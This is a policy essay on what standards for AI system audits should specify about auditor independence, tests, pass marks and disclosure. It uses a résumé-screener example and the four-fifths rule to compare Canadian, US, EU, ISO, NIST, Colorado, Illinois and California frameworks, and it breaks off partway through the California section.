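# What a standard for AI system audits should specify about auditors, tests and disclosure

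## What an AI audit is and what a standard for one must settle

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria. It ends in a reported conclusion that someone is accountable for. Many of the audits that laws now call for concern automated decision systems, meaning software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends to make or help make decisions about people. Employers use these systems to sort job applicants, lenders to judge loan applications, and governments to flag benefit claims for review.

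AI auditing takes its name and much of its logic from financial auditing, whose rules took a long time to settle. English law first required company audits in the mid-19th century, when auditors had no uniform standards or set training. In the United States, independent audits became standard in the financial markets only in the 1930s, after Congress responded to the 1929 crash by requiring audited statements from public companies. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) retells this history as a guide for AI auditing, which was then still new. It cites an estimate by Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, that only 10 to 20 reputable firms did AI audits.

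An invented example helps explain the vocabulary. A vendor sells a résumé screener, a program that processes job applications and selects which ones go to a human recruiter. An employer uses it to screen 500 applicants, 400 from group A and 100 from group B, which could be men and women or two ethnic groups. The screener selects 120 people from group A and 22 from group B.

### Audits and their neighbours

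The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines a software audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to criteria such as regulations, standards and procedures. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, likewise call for a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards fixed in advance. So an audit needs criteria set before it begins and an auditor who isn't just assessing their own work.

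An impact assessment is the organisation's own account of a system's likely effects and safeguards, usually written before the system is used. The employer in the example would describe who the screener might disadvantage and what it plans to do about that. Canadian federal departments complete a government questionnaire for this purpose, once at the start of design and again before the system goes into production.

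An evaluation measures how a system behaves. Anyone can run one, for any purpose, and it needs no pass mark. Counting how many of the 100 people from group B the screener selected, which was 22, is an evaluation. That count becomes part of an audit when an independent party compares it with a stated criterion and signs a conclusion.

Certification is a statement by an auditing body that a person, product or management system meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition by an oversight body that an auditing organisation is competent and impartial. A certificate would cover the screener or the vendor's procedures, while accreditation would cover the firm that issued the certificate. In a related arrangement for some high-risk AI systems, EU member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to check whether a system meets the legal requirements.

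In *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance are often used interchangeably, and warned that the terms could lose their meaning. For example, a 2021 bill in Washington, DC, would have required businesses to assess the impact of their own algorithms every year, and it also called these self-assessments "audits".

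### The people involved

The auditor checks the system or practices of an organisation, which is called the auditee. In the screener case either company could be the auditee, and the choice matters because the vendor holds the code while the employer holds the record of who applied and who got through. A regulator may require the audit, read it or act on it. The 500 applicants have the most at stake but usually take no part in the audit. Other people rely on the report without having commissioned it, such as a second employer deciding whether to buy the same screener.

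Internal auditors work for the auditee. They can see everything and can step in before launch, which outsiders cannot easily do. But they are less credible because, as Verma and colleagues note, companies rarely share internal results with outsiders, who do not regard such audits as independent. To reduce this problem, US bank regulators suggest that the internal team checking a model be separate from the team that built or uses it.

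Contracted auditors come from outside, but the auditee hires them. The German Marshall Fund paper calls a contracted audit "second-party" and keeps "third-party" for an auditor who comes entirely from outside. Yet it also describes audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, as third-party, although the platforms choose their own auditors. A wider definition avoids this inconsistency by counting any auditor outside both the auditee and its business partners as third-party, whoever pays the fee. A standard must then address payment separately and openly.

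Uninvited auditors, typically journalists or academics, have no contract, so no client can withhold their findings. In the best-known case, ProPublica journalists analyzed COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, and reported bias against Black defendants. But uninvited auditors have to work with whatever data an outsider can get, sometimes at legal risk. US researchers long worried that testing a website in violation of its terms of service might count as computer crime, until a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a consumer site's terms does not.

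An auditor's distance from the auditee thus depends partly on money and employment, but Bogen adds the more practical measure of who decides which systems the auditor examines, which questions the auditor asks, and whether the findings are made public. A contracted auditor who decides all three might be more independent than an academic who depends on the company for data.

### What every audit contains

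An audit has a scope, which is what the auditor examines, and criteria, which are stated conditions that the audited system or organisation either meets or fails. For its March 2022 report on algorithms at Dutch government agencies, the Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms already in use. It favoured those with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of misuse, and included both simple decision trees and more complex systems. The Court had set out its criteria in 2021, under the headings of governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics.

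At least two auditors per agency gathered evidence by reading documents, interviewing staff and observing the work. The agencies could then respond and supply more material before a reassessment. The auditors concluded that three of the nine algorithms met the requirements and six did not.

The evidence an auditor can gather about software depends heavily on access. With black-box access an auditor can test only inputs and outputs, while with white-box access the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, code and data. Black-box access is enough for a paired test, in which the auditor submits two résumés that differ in only one trait, such as the applicant's name, and compares the results. Inspecting the software will not reveal some problems, such as recruiters routinely overriding the screener for some applicants and not for others. This is why UK regulators list "governance" audits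 of procedures alongside technical audits of code and data and empirical audits of inputs and outputs.

Finally, a conclusion carries a level of assurance, which is how much confidence the auditor claims in it. Accountants, who supplied the terms, distinguish "reasonable" assurance, which is high but short of certainty, from the lower "limited" assurance. An auditor giving reasonable assurance states that the auditee complies, while one giving limited assurance states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. For the screener, reasonable assurance might mean recomputing every figure from the employer's raw logs, and limited assurance might mean reading the employer's spreadsheet and asking some questions about it. Both could end in a document headed "audit report", so a reader who does not know the level can badly misjudge how far to rely on the conclusion.

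### The screener's numbers and the four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical criterion for hiring tools long predates AI screening. It starts with each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the system selects. Dividing a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group gives its impact ratio.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
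| A | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 100 | 22 | 22% | 0.73 |

The screener's ratio is below 0.8, which is a warning sign under the US "four-fifths" rule of thumb. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor adopted together. *Adoption of Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978) replaced two differing sets of federal guidelines with this one. Under the current regulation (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact", a substantially different rate of selection that works against a group.

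In the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition" of discrimination. They gave examples where it misses adverse impact and where it signals adverse impact without enough evidence. If an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, and this disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people but only 4% of other white people, the pass rates are 90% and 96%. The ratio is 0.94, well above the rule's threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is national and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, which is below the threshold, but four hires are too few to support any finding.

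Even a sound finding of adverse impact only starts an inquiry. Under the guidelines, the employer must then show that the procedure is job-related, justify it in some other lawful way, or switch to a procedure without the impact. The guidelines cover the review of application forms, so they apply to a résumé screener. The screener's ratio of 0.73 would require the employer to take one of these steps, unless the numbers were too small. They are not large, since two more selections from group B would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8. How strong the ratio is as evidence depends on its margin of error.

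The rule's legal footing is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines, though still in effect, rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. It objected that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the commission had not yet issued a final rule, and that its agenda projected a final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027.

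None of this changes how impact ratios are calculated, and they are also used outside federal enforcement, notably in New York City's hiring law. But anyone who writes 0.8 into an audit standard today should give a reason for the number, since the federal guidelines may soon no longer provide one.

### Audit-washing

Suppose the vendor pays a consultancy to confirm that it has a written fairness policy, then advertises the screener as "independently audited". The advertisement is true, but group B is no better off. This is called audit-washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", and it means using a weak audit to give a system credit it has not earned. Goodman and Trehu of the German Marshall Fund were early to explain why vague standards invite it. Where no one has fixed the criteria or the method, the auditee can pick easy ones, and outsiders cannot tell an easy audit from a demanding one.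 Goodman and Trehu argued that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce.

Their examples fail in different ways. HireVue, a company that sells AI hiring software, marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit, and critics then questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope. Google submitted a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against it several times. The assessment came out of a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, and in such assessments the assessor measures a company against its own goals instead of an outside standard.

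Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit had honest and capable auditors, but that was not enough. They were independent enough to publish 89 pages of sharp criticism, but no benchmark defined success and nothing obliged the company to act. Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would not make every change the auditors called for.

A few selected cases can't show how common audit-washing is, but they make it hard to dismiss. The same paper also acknowledges drawbacks to precision. Companies may do no more than what the auditor measures. Compliance is a heavier burden for small firms than for large ones. An audit can also lend respectability to a tool that rests on bad science and perhaps should not exist.

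### Two kinds of standard, three questions

A standard can apply to AI systems or to audits of them. A standard for AI systems sets out what the systems must do, for example that no group's selection rate may fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A standard for audits sets out how auditors must check the systems, for example by using twelve months of real applications and reporting the number of applicants whose group was unknown. Finance separates the two kinds of standard. In the United States, a private board writes the accounting rules that companies' financial statements must follow, and a separate body, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, oversees the auditors who check those statements.

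AI laws often set a standard for conduct without setting one for how to test compliance. The Washington, DC, bill prohibited forms of discrimination that civil rights lawyers already understood well, but let businesses choose how to check for them. Two firms with identical screening tools could have reported quite different results, both in good faith.

An audit standard has to settle who may audit. That includes what auditors must know, which ties to the auditee disqualify them, who chooses and pays them, and whether anyone accredits their firms.

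A standard also has to settle which tests the auditor runs, and on what evidence. Bogen describes a range from open-ended exploration of possible harms to the measurement of a single metric. The impact ratio is at the narrow end. Narrow tests are good at forcing action because a number below a threshold is hard to dispute, but an auditor who computes only that ratio will not notice that the screener rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history. Bogen also recommends that evaluators fix the threshold of concern before they test, so that they cannot adjust it to fit the result.

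Finally, a standard must settle what the auditor or auditee discloses, and to whom. Bogen would have auditors disclose at least their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. The version matters because a vendor may update a screener many times between audits. HireVue made its audit available on its website, but only to readers who first signed a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement restricted how they could discuss the result, which made the audit difficult to compare with others.

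## What impact assessments and management standards leave out

Most frameworks that governments and standards bodies have written for organisations to assess their AI systems call for an impact assessment, which the software industry prefers to an outside audit, or a management process. They differ in how firmly they specify who checks a system, which test and evidence to use, what counts as a pass, and who sees the result. The résumé screener with an impact ratio of 0.73 is a useful test of these frameworks, because one that firmly specified these points would at least reveal that ratio.

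### Canada's questionnaire and its reviewers

Canada's framework is the only one discussed here that gives each system a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has bound federal departments since April 2020. A later revision, outlined in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, extended it to internal services such as hiring. A federal department would have to follow the directive to use the screener, but a private employer would not.

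The department starts with an online questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Data and likely impact account for 107 of the risk points, and the algorithm itself for only 15. The tool assigns the system to one of four impact levels based on its risk score as a percentage of the maximum, with each level spanning about 25 percentage points. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%.

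Suppose the screener scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III ("high impact"). If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, just over the 80% line, the risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the screener moves to Level II. The level determines which safeguards the department must apply. In the directive's 2023 text, for example, a human had to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II.

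Officials answer all the questions themselves in both rounds, and in the first there may be no system to test yet. They publish the final results. If they don't know an answer, the instructions tell them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because officials get no credit for measures they don't know about. On risk questions, though, a department that doesn't know how a vendor's algorithm works can score as less risky than one that has looked into it and found a problem.

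The *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for outside review starting at Level II, with at least one expert for systems at Levels II and III and at least two for systems at Level IV. Reviewers need five years of relevant experience, but the department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. They must also disclose conflicts of interest, and payment for the review counts as a possible conflict. However, the department picks the reviewers and decides whether it has dealt with their conflicts.

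These reviewers check the questionnaire and its supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". *Complete the review checklist* has them consider, for instance, whether the documentation supports the answers. A reviewer could therefore approve the screener's file without calculating a selection rate. The disclosure rules are stronger. The report should give the reviewer's name and the model version, and the department must publish the report or a plain-language summary before launch. The department doesn't have to accept the recommendations, and the guide only encourages it to publish a response.

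A system at Level I gets no peer review. A machine-learning system used in employment insurance received that rating under an older questionnaire, according to its published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*.

The directive's 2023 text required departments to set up processes for testing data and models for "unintended biases" before launch, but it gave no metric, sample size or threshold. *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government amended the directive in June 2025, in part to improve testing and monitoring. A consultation draft from November 2024 had proposed testing for accuracy as well, but its testing clause still had no pass mark. The draft also proposed keeping a record of complaints and of decisions in which staff overrode the system, which an auditor could use to check how recruiters treated the screener's rankings.

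### A US bill that lets companies define success

The proposed *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, which Senator Ron Wyden and seven colleagues introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, would require large private companies to assess the automated systems they use for critical decisions, including those about employment. According to Congress.wiki's (2025) summary, the related House bill would require companies to assess their systems before and after deployment and send an annual summary to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A searchable public repository would hold limited information about each algorithm.

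Companies would have to evaluate how their systems perform, including any differences between groups, so the screener's employer would probably find its low ratio. But each company would define successful performance and choose metrics for itself, and no outsider would have to check the work. The House bill on Congress Docket, *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, would also let a company report that it found some requirements infeasible and explain why. The FTC could close some of these gaps by prescribing the format of the reports and adding its own criteria.

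Congress has shown little interest in the bill. Its history on LegiScan, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, lists no Senate action after its referral to committee on the day Wyden introduced it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The EU's self-checks and outside checks

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental-rights assessment from certain organisations that use high-risk systems: public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that score creditworthiness, and insurers that price life or health cover. A private employer that uses a résumé screener doesn't have to do one. Before first use, the organisations covered must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it will affect, what harm it might do, how people will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong. They send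 the results to the regulator, and public authorities also enter a summary in an EU database. Article 27 doesn't require them to test the system, and it sets no level of risk above which a system can't be used.

The provider, usually the company that built the system, is responsible for the conformity assessment, which takes place before the system goes on the market. In one route, a self-check, the provider verifies its own quality management and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. In the other, a notified body examines both. The notified body can also obtain the training and test data, run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate, and inspect the model itself if it cannot otherwise determine whether the system complies.

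Providers check their own hiring systems for compliance. Article 43 reserves assessment by notified bodies mainly for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, although Verma and colleagues describe these bodies as evaluating employment systems too. Even a biometrics provider may choose to check its own system if it has fully applied the official European standards. AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, follows the procedure for those products.

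The Act's testing requirements are stricter than those of the other frameworks here. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider must therefore commit to a pass mark in advance, as Bogen recommends, but it chooses both the metric and the mark. The screener's vendor could choose overall accuracy as its main metric and set a lenient limit for differences between groups. Regulators can demand the technical file that contains the test reports, but the public database has only a description of the system and its instructions for use. Those instructions must state the system's expected accuracy.

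None of this applies yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the screener, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Late standards were a main reason for the delay. The European Commission had asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's general requirements into technical standards by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025, and at that point they were aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The law presumes that a provider who follows an official standard complies with the requirements that standard covers, so these standards will largely determine what "appropriate" accuracy or bias testing means in practice. *A Chain Is Only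 as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) finds that the Act offers little guidance on who should take part in an audit or which qualities auditors should evaluate.

### Process standards

A process standard sets requirements for how an organisation works but lets the organisation decide what results are good enough. The best-known one for AI is the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess risks and impacts, audit itself, have senior managers review the findings, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, some on testing, and the organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission. Outside bodies can certify the management system, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements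 for those bodies.

The screener's vendor could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by following a threshold it chose itself. Its written procedure might require staff to compare selection rates once a year and refer any impact ratio below 0.6 to a committee. If staff found a ratio of 0.73, they would file the result and take no action. The certification auditor would find a documented procedure, a responsible team and records showing that the team followed it. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify an impact ratio, so the auditor would have no number in the standard to overrule the vendor's 0.6. Another vendor might pass without comparing groups at all, if its risk assessment gave a plausible reason for testing something else.

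The certificate would still be useful. A vendor with no procedures would probably never have calculated the ratio, and the records would help anyone who investigated later. But the certificate covers only how the vendor works, so a buyer who reads it as a statement about the screener would be misled.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is looser still. It is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It groups good practice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations should evaluate fairness, document the results, and involve either independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each user decides how much risk is acceptable.

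NIST has since begun work on a standard for AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and published an outline in July 2025. The outline is part of its "zero drafts" project, in which NIST writes an early text and hands it to private standards bodies to develop. The standard is meant to cover many kinds of AI, so even a finished version would probably not specify which ratio an auditor should calculate for a résumé screener, or how many applicants the calculation needs.

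### Colorado's shift from assessment to notice

Colorado adopted a modest duty to assess AI systems and soon dropped it. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination and complete annual impact assessments. A company that found and fixed its own violation would have had a legal defence if it otherwise followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

Colorado legislators repealed the state's AI Act before it took effect (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk (2026) counts the impact assessments and the duty of care among the old law's most controversial parts, and the replacement has neither. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower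 Statute* (2026).

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires developers to tell the companies that use their systems about intended uses, training data and known limitations. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the system's role in the decision. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and request a human review, which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers and employers must keep compliance records for three years, but neither has to test anything or undergo an audit.

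The attorney general's draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require an employer to give the main reasons for a rejection and, if one of them was a score, to disclose the score. The employer could not refer only to its "internal standards or policies". The attorney general's office scheduled a public hearing for October 26, 2026 (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026).

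These are real gains for individuals, and Canada's published scores give a rejected applicant nothing comparable. But discrimination by a screener usually shows up only when results are totaled by group. Each of the 78 rejected applicants from group B could learn their own score and the reasons for it without finding out that the screener selected 22% of their group and 30% of the other. The new law doesn't assign anyone to combine the cases, though the attorney general could do so during an investigation, using the three years of records.

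### Why drafters leave the tests open

One good reason for leaving tests unspecified is that systems differ. An impact ratio suits a tool that selects people for something they want, but it is misleading for a tool that flags benefit claims for investigation, because the group flagged most often would get the best possible ratio, 1.00. Colorado's legislators gave a similar reason for leaving details to later rules, finding that the right content for a disclosure may vary by field.

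Methods also become outdated. Canada has reviewed its directive four times since 2019, and the Treasury Board can update it much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. The four-fifths rule has stayed in US federal guidelines for decades despite its known failures. A law that named one bias metric today might keep auditors calculating it long after researchers had found a better one. The EU's AI Act doesn't prescribe a technique for making AI decisions explainable. Verma and colleagues recognise that this leaves ample room for interpretation, but they also see it as a chance to try out and validate different methods.

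Regulators often lack the staff to write detailed tests or check the results. The House version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act would create a new technology bureau at the FTC, which suggests its sponsors doubted the agency's existing staff could do the work. Detailed rules also cost companies money. In *Auditing algorithms* (2022), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, wrote that any new audit requirements would have to be proportionate and that regulators should weigh them against the cost to firms.

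I find these arguments convincing on metrics and thresholds, and much weaker on everything else.

A rule that the auditor must not have built the system would apply to both a screener and a benefits tool, and it would not go out of date. The same is true of rules to name the version tested, set the pass mark beforehand and publish it. A short-staffed regulator arguably needs such rules most, because reports in a common form take less time to read and compare. In the same paper, the DRCF said that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

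### What researchers have built in the meantime

By late 2024, audit designers in at least one part of the field had not settled on common roles and methods, which defenders of flexibility hope will emerge gradually. Davis and colleagues reviewed the literature on system integration audits, which check how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with their users and surroundings, and with other systems. For the screener, such an audit would cover the recruiters who act on its rankings as well as the model.

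The team searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from its own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, three reviewers screened the rest and kept 58. They then coded each document for the people involved, the qualities under assessment and the form of the results.

Over half of the 58 documents name no explicit auditor role. Most of those that use the word "auditor" omit the auditor's position and qualifications. About two-thirds divide the checking among several roles, often without making clear who leads or who is responsible for the conclusion. Davis and colleagues counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard or certification. In aerospace, by contrast, outside auditors must complete set training and work to a recognised standard. The team concludes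 that the AI audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

These figures describe research more than paid audit work. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method without applying an existing one, and the search favoured academic work. The team also excluded ISO and IEEE standards, so it would not have counted one that defined the auditor's role, though any of the 58 documents could have cited such a standard.

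The frameworks themselves compare as follows.

| Framework | Who checks | Test | Evidence | Pass mark | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department, plus outside experts from Level II | Bias testing, method left open | Questionnaire answers and documents | None; the score sets the safeguards | The public |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (proposed) | The company | Performance and group differences, metrics left open | The company's own data and records | The company's own | The FTC; the public gets limited details |
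| EU fundamental-rights assessment | The organisation using the system | None | Its own description of uses and risks | None | The regulator; a public summary from public authorities |
| EU conformity, self-check | The provider | Testing before sale, metrics left open | The provider's technical file | The provider's own, fixed in advance | Regulators; the public gets a description and instructions |
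| EU conformity, outside body | A notified body | Review of the provider's tests, and its own if needed | Technical file, data and sometimes the model | The Act's requirements, without fixed numbers | The provider and regulators; the public gets limited details |
| NIST framework | The organisation, with outside assessors if it wishes | Left open | Left open | The organisation's own | Whoever the organisation chooses |
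| ISO/IEC 42001 | Internal auditors, plus a certification body if the organisation wants a certificate | Whether the management system meets the standard | Procedures, records and interviews | The standard's clauses, with no threshold for results | The organisation and the certification body; others may see the certificate |
| Colorado's law from 2027 | No one for the system; a human reviewer for single decisions on request | None | Compliance records | None | Each rejected person, for their own case |

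## What the laws that mention AI auditors specify

Unlike most of the frameworks above, three state laws from the summer of 2026 set rules for AI auditors. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year. California will require AI auditors to register with the state and, under a separate law, will recognise those that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The laws have fairly detailed rules on conflicts of interest and payment, but none specifies a test an auditor must run or a result a system must reach.

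### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own promises

The Illinois law, SB 315, covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million need an audit. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law does not cover a résumé screener, even one that treats group B badly.

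California and New York also regulate these developers, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Another law firm, Cooley, compares the new duty with the third-party audits under the EU's Digital Services Act in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Cooley sees a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended.

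The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports a narrower reading of the auditor's job. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer approaches ten matters, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify a dangerous model, the safeguards it then applies, and the risks of using its models internally. The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which mostly means whether the framework covers the ten matters and whether the developer has followed it. The requirements also include some duties to publish reports and avoid false statements about risk.

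Because the developer writes its own thresholds, an auditor will find it harder to report deviations from a vague framework than from a specific one. Suppose one developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to assist cyberattacks before release. The auditor finds that staff tested three models and skipped a fourth, and reports a deviation. A second developer also skips its fourth model, but its framework promises testing only "where warranted", and its staff decided that this model didn't warrant it. The auditor would struggle to report a deviation in the second case.

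The penalties give developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and the audit report describing the deviation goes to the Attorney General, who brings the cases. The Attorney General can't sue over a commitment that no one can check. Publication offers some protection because critics can point to an evasive framework, but the Act gives the auditor no benchmark for calling a framework too weak.

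Illinois is more specific about who may do the audit. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Read literally, the experience requirement doesn't cover the team the firm assigns to the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.

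An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly fail the financial-interest rule, but one with a large consulting contract might not, because the Act does not define "financial interest". The Act also does not explicitly bar auditors from auditing a framework they helped to write. Instead, the report must disclose the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any conflicts that team members have.

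The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a written body of rules, but AI auditing has no equivalent. An AI auditor could still borrow the general parts of financial practice, such as planning the work and gathering enough evidence to support each finding. But those rules won't help the auditor decide whether a developer's cyberattack test was adequate, and the Act doesn't direct any agency to write rules that would.

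#### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can impose security conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying. These conditions are reasonable when a file describes how to get a model to help with a weapon, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to defend a finding later or show a second auditor how they reached it.

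The Act refers to materials and never mentions the auditor running tests on the model, and it doesn't settle whether access to the model is reasonably necessary. An auditor could argue that it is, since the list isn't exhaustive. A developer could reply that checking compliance with a framework takes only documents, records and interviews.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and assess internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. It must also describe the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed, and name the people involved. The lead auditor must sign it. The Act doesn't set a level of assurance, so readers would have to work out from the methods section whether "substantially complied" is based on test logs for every model or on a week of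 interviews.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, on grounds that include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. No clause requires the developer to give them an unredacted copy, but the Act's drafters seem to have expected the state to get one sometimes, because the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests.

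Even with these gaps, the Illinois law specifies more about disclosure than the EU's rules for conformity assessments do, since outsiders will see at least part of the auditor's own report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the Illinois, New York and California laws together form a national standard in practice, because the developers they cover operate in all three states. That makes Illinois's wording the effective standard for audits for now.

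### California's registry of auditors

California's AB 1405 applies to AI systems of any size, so it could cover an audit of the résumé screener. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of internal controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". It regulates the people who sell audits that other California laws call for, or that companies buy to check their compliance with those laws, but it doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit. It probably wouldn't cover a test that the screener's vendor commissioned only for a sales brochure.

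California's Government Operations Agency must open an online registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Applicants supply their contact details, the California laws under which they audit, any certifications or accreditations they hold, and a description of their services of up to 500 words. They also file a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards they apply and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They may redact trade secrets from this procedure.

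Registration requires no exam or minimum experience. An auditor with no accreditation can leave that part of the form blank. Registration is therefore much weaker than accreditation, and the agency must publish a prominent statement that registration isn't an endorsement.

#### Conflicts of interest

The conflict-of-interest rules are the strongest part of AB 1405. Suppose a consultancy wants to audit the screener vendor's controls against discrimination.

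An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the auditee, so a consultancy that designed the controls being audited can't do the audit. This would rule out a common arrangement in which a firm advises a client on compliance and then certifies the result. Illinois has no explicit rule against self-review.

A more general clause bars auditors with any financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie by itself. A consultancy that earned most of its income from the vendor's other projects could be barred, but the clause sets no percentage, so someone would have to argue that this income could reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

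Suppose one of the consultancy's employees left the vendor eight months ago. If she helped build the screener, the consultancy can't assign her to the audit until 12 months have passed. But it can assign her immediately if she only handled the vendor's payroll, because the rule covers only people who had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit.

The rule on future jobs is looser. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the vendor while they are working on it, but they may apply as soon as they finish. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. The enacted rule only delays the application, so an auditor who hopes to work for the vendor still has a reason to go easy on it.

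#### Competence, standards and the report

AB 1405 requires an audit team to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" for the audit. A collective test makes sense because an audit of the screener's controls needs someone who understands selection rates, someone who can read code and logs, and someone who knows employment law, and few people can do all three. But the auditing firm initially decides whether its own team meets the test, and the law lists no specific skills for auditing a hiring tool.

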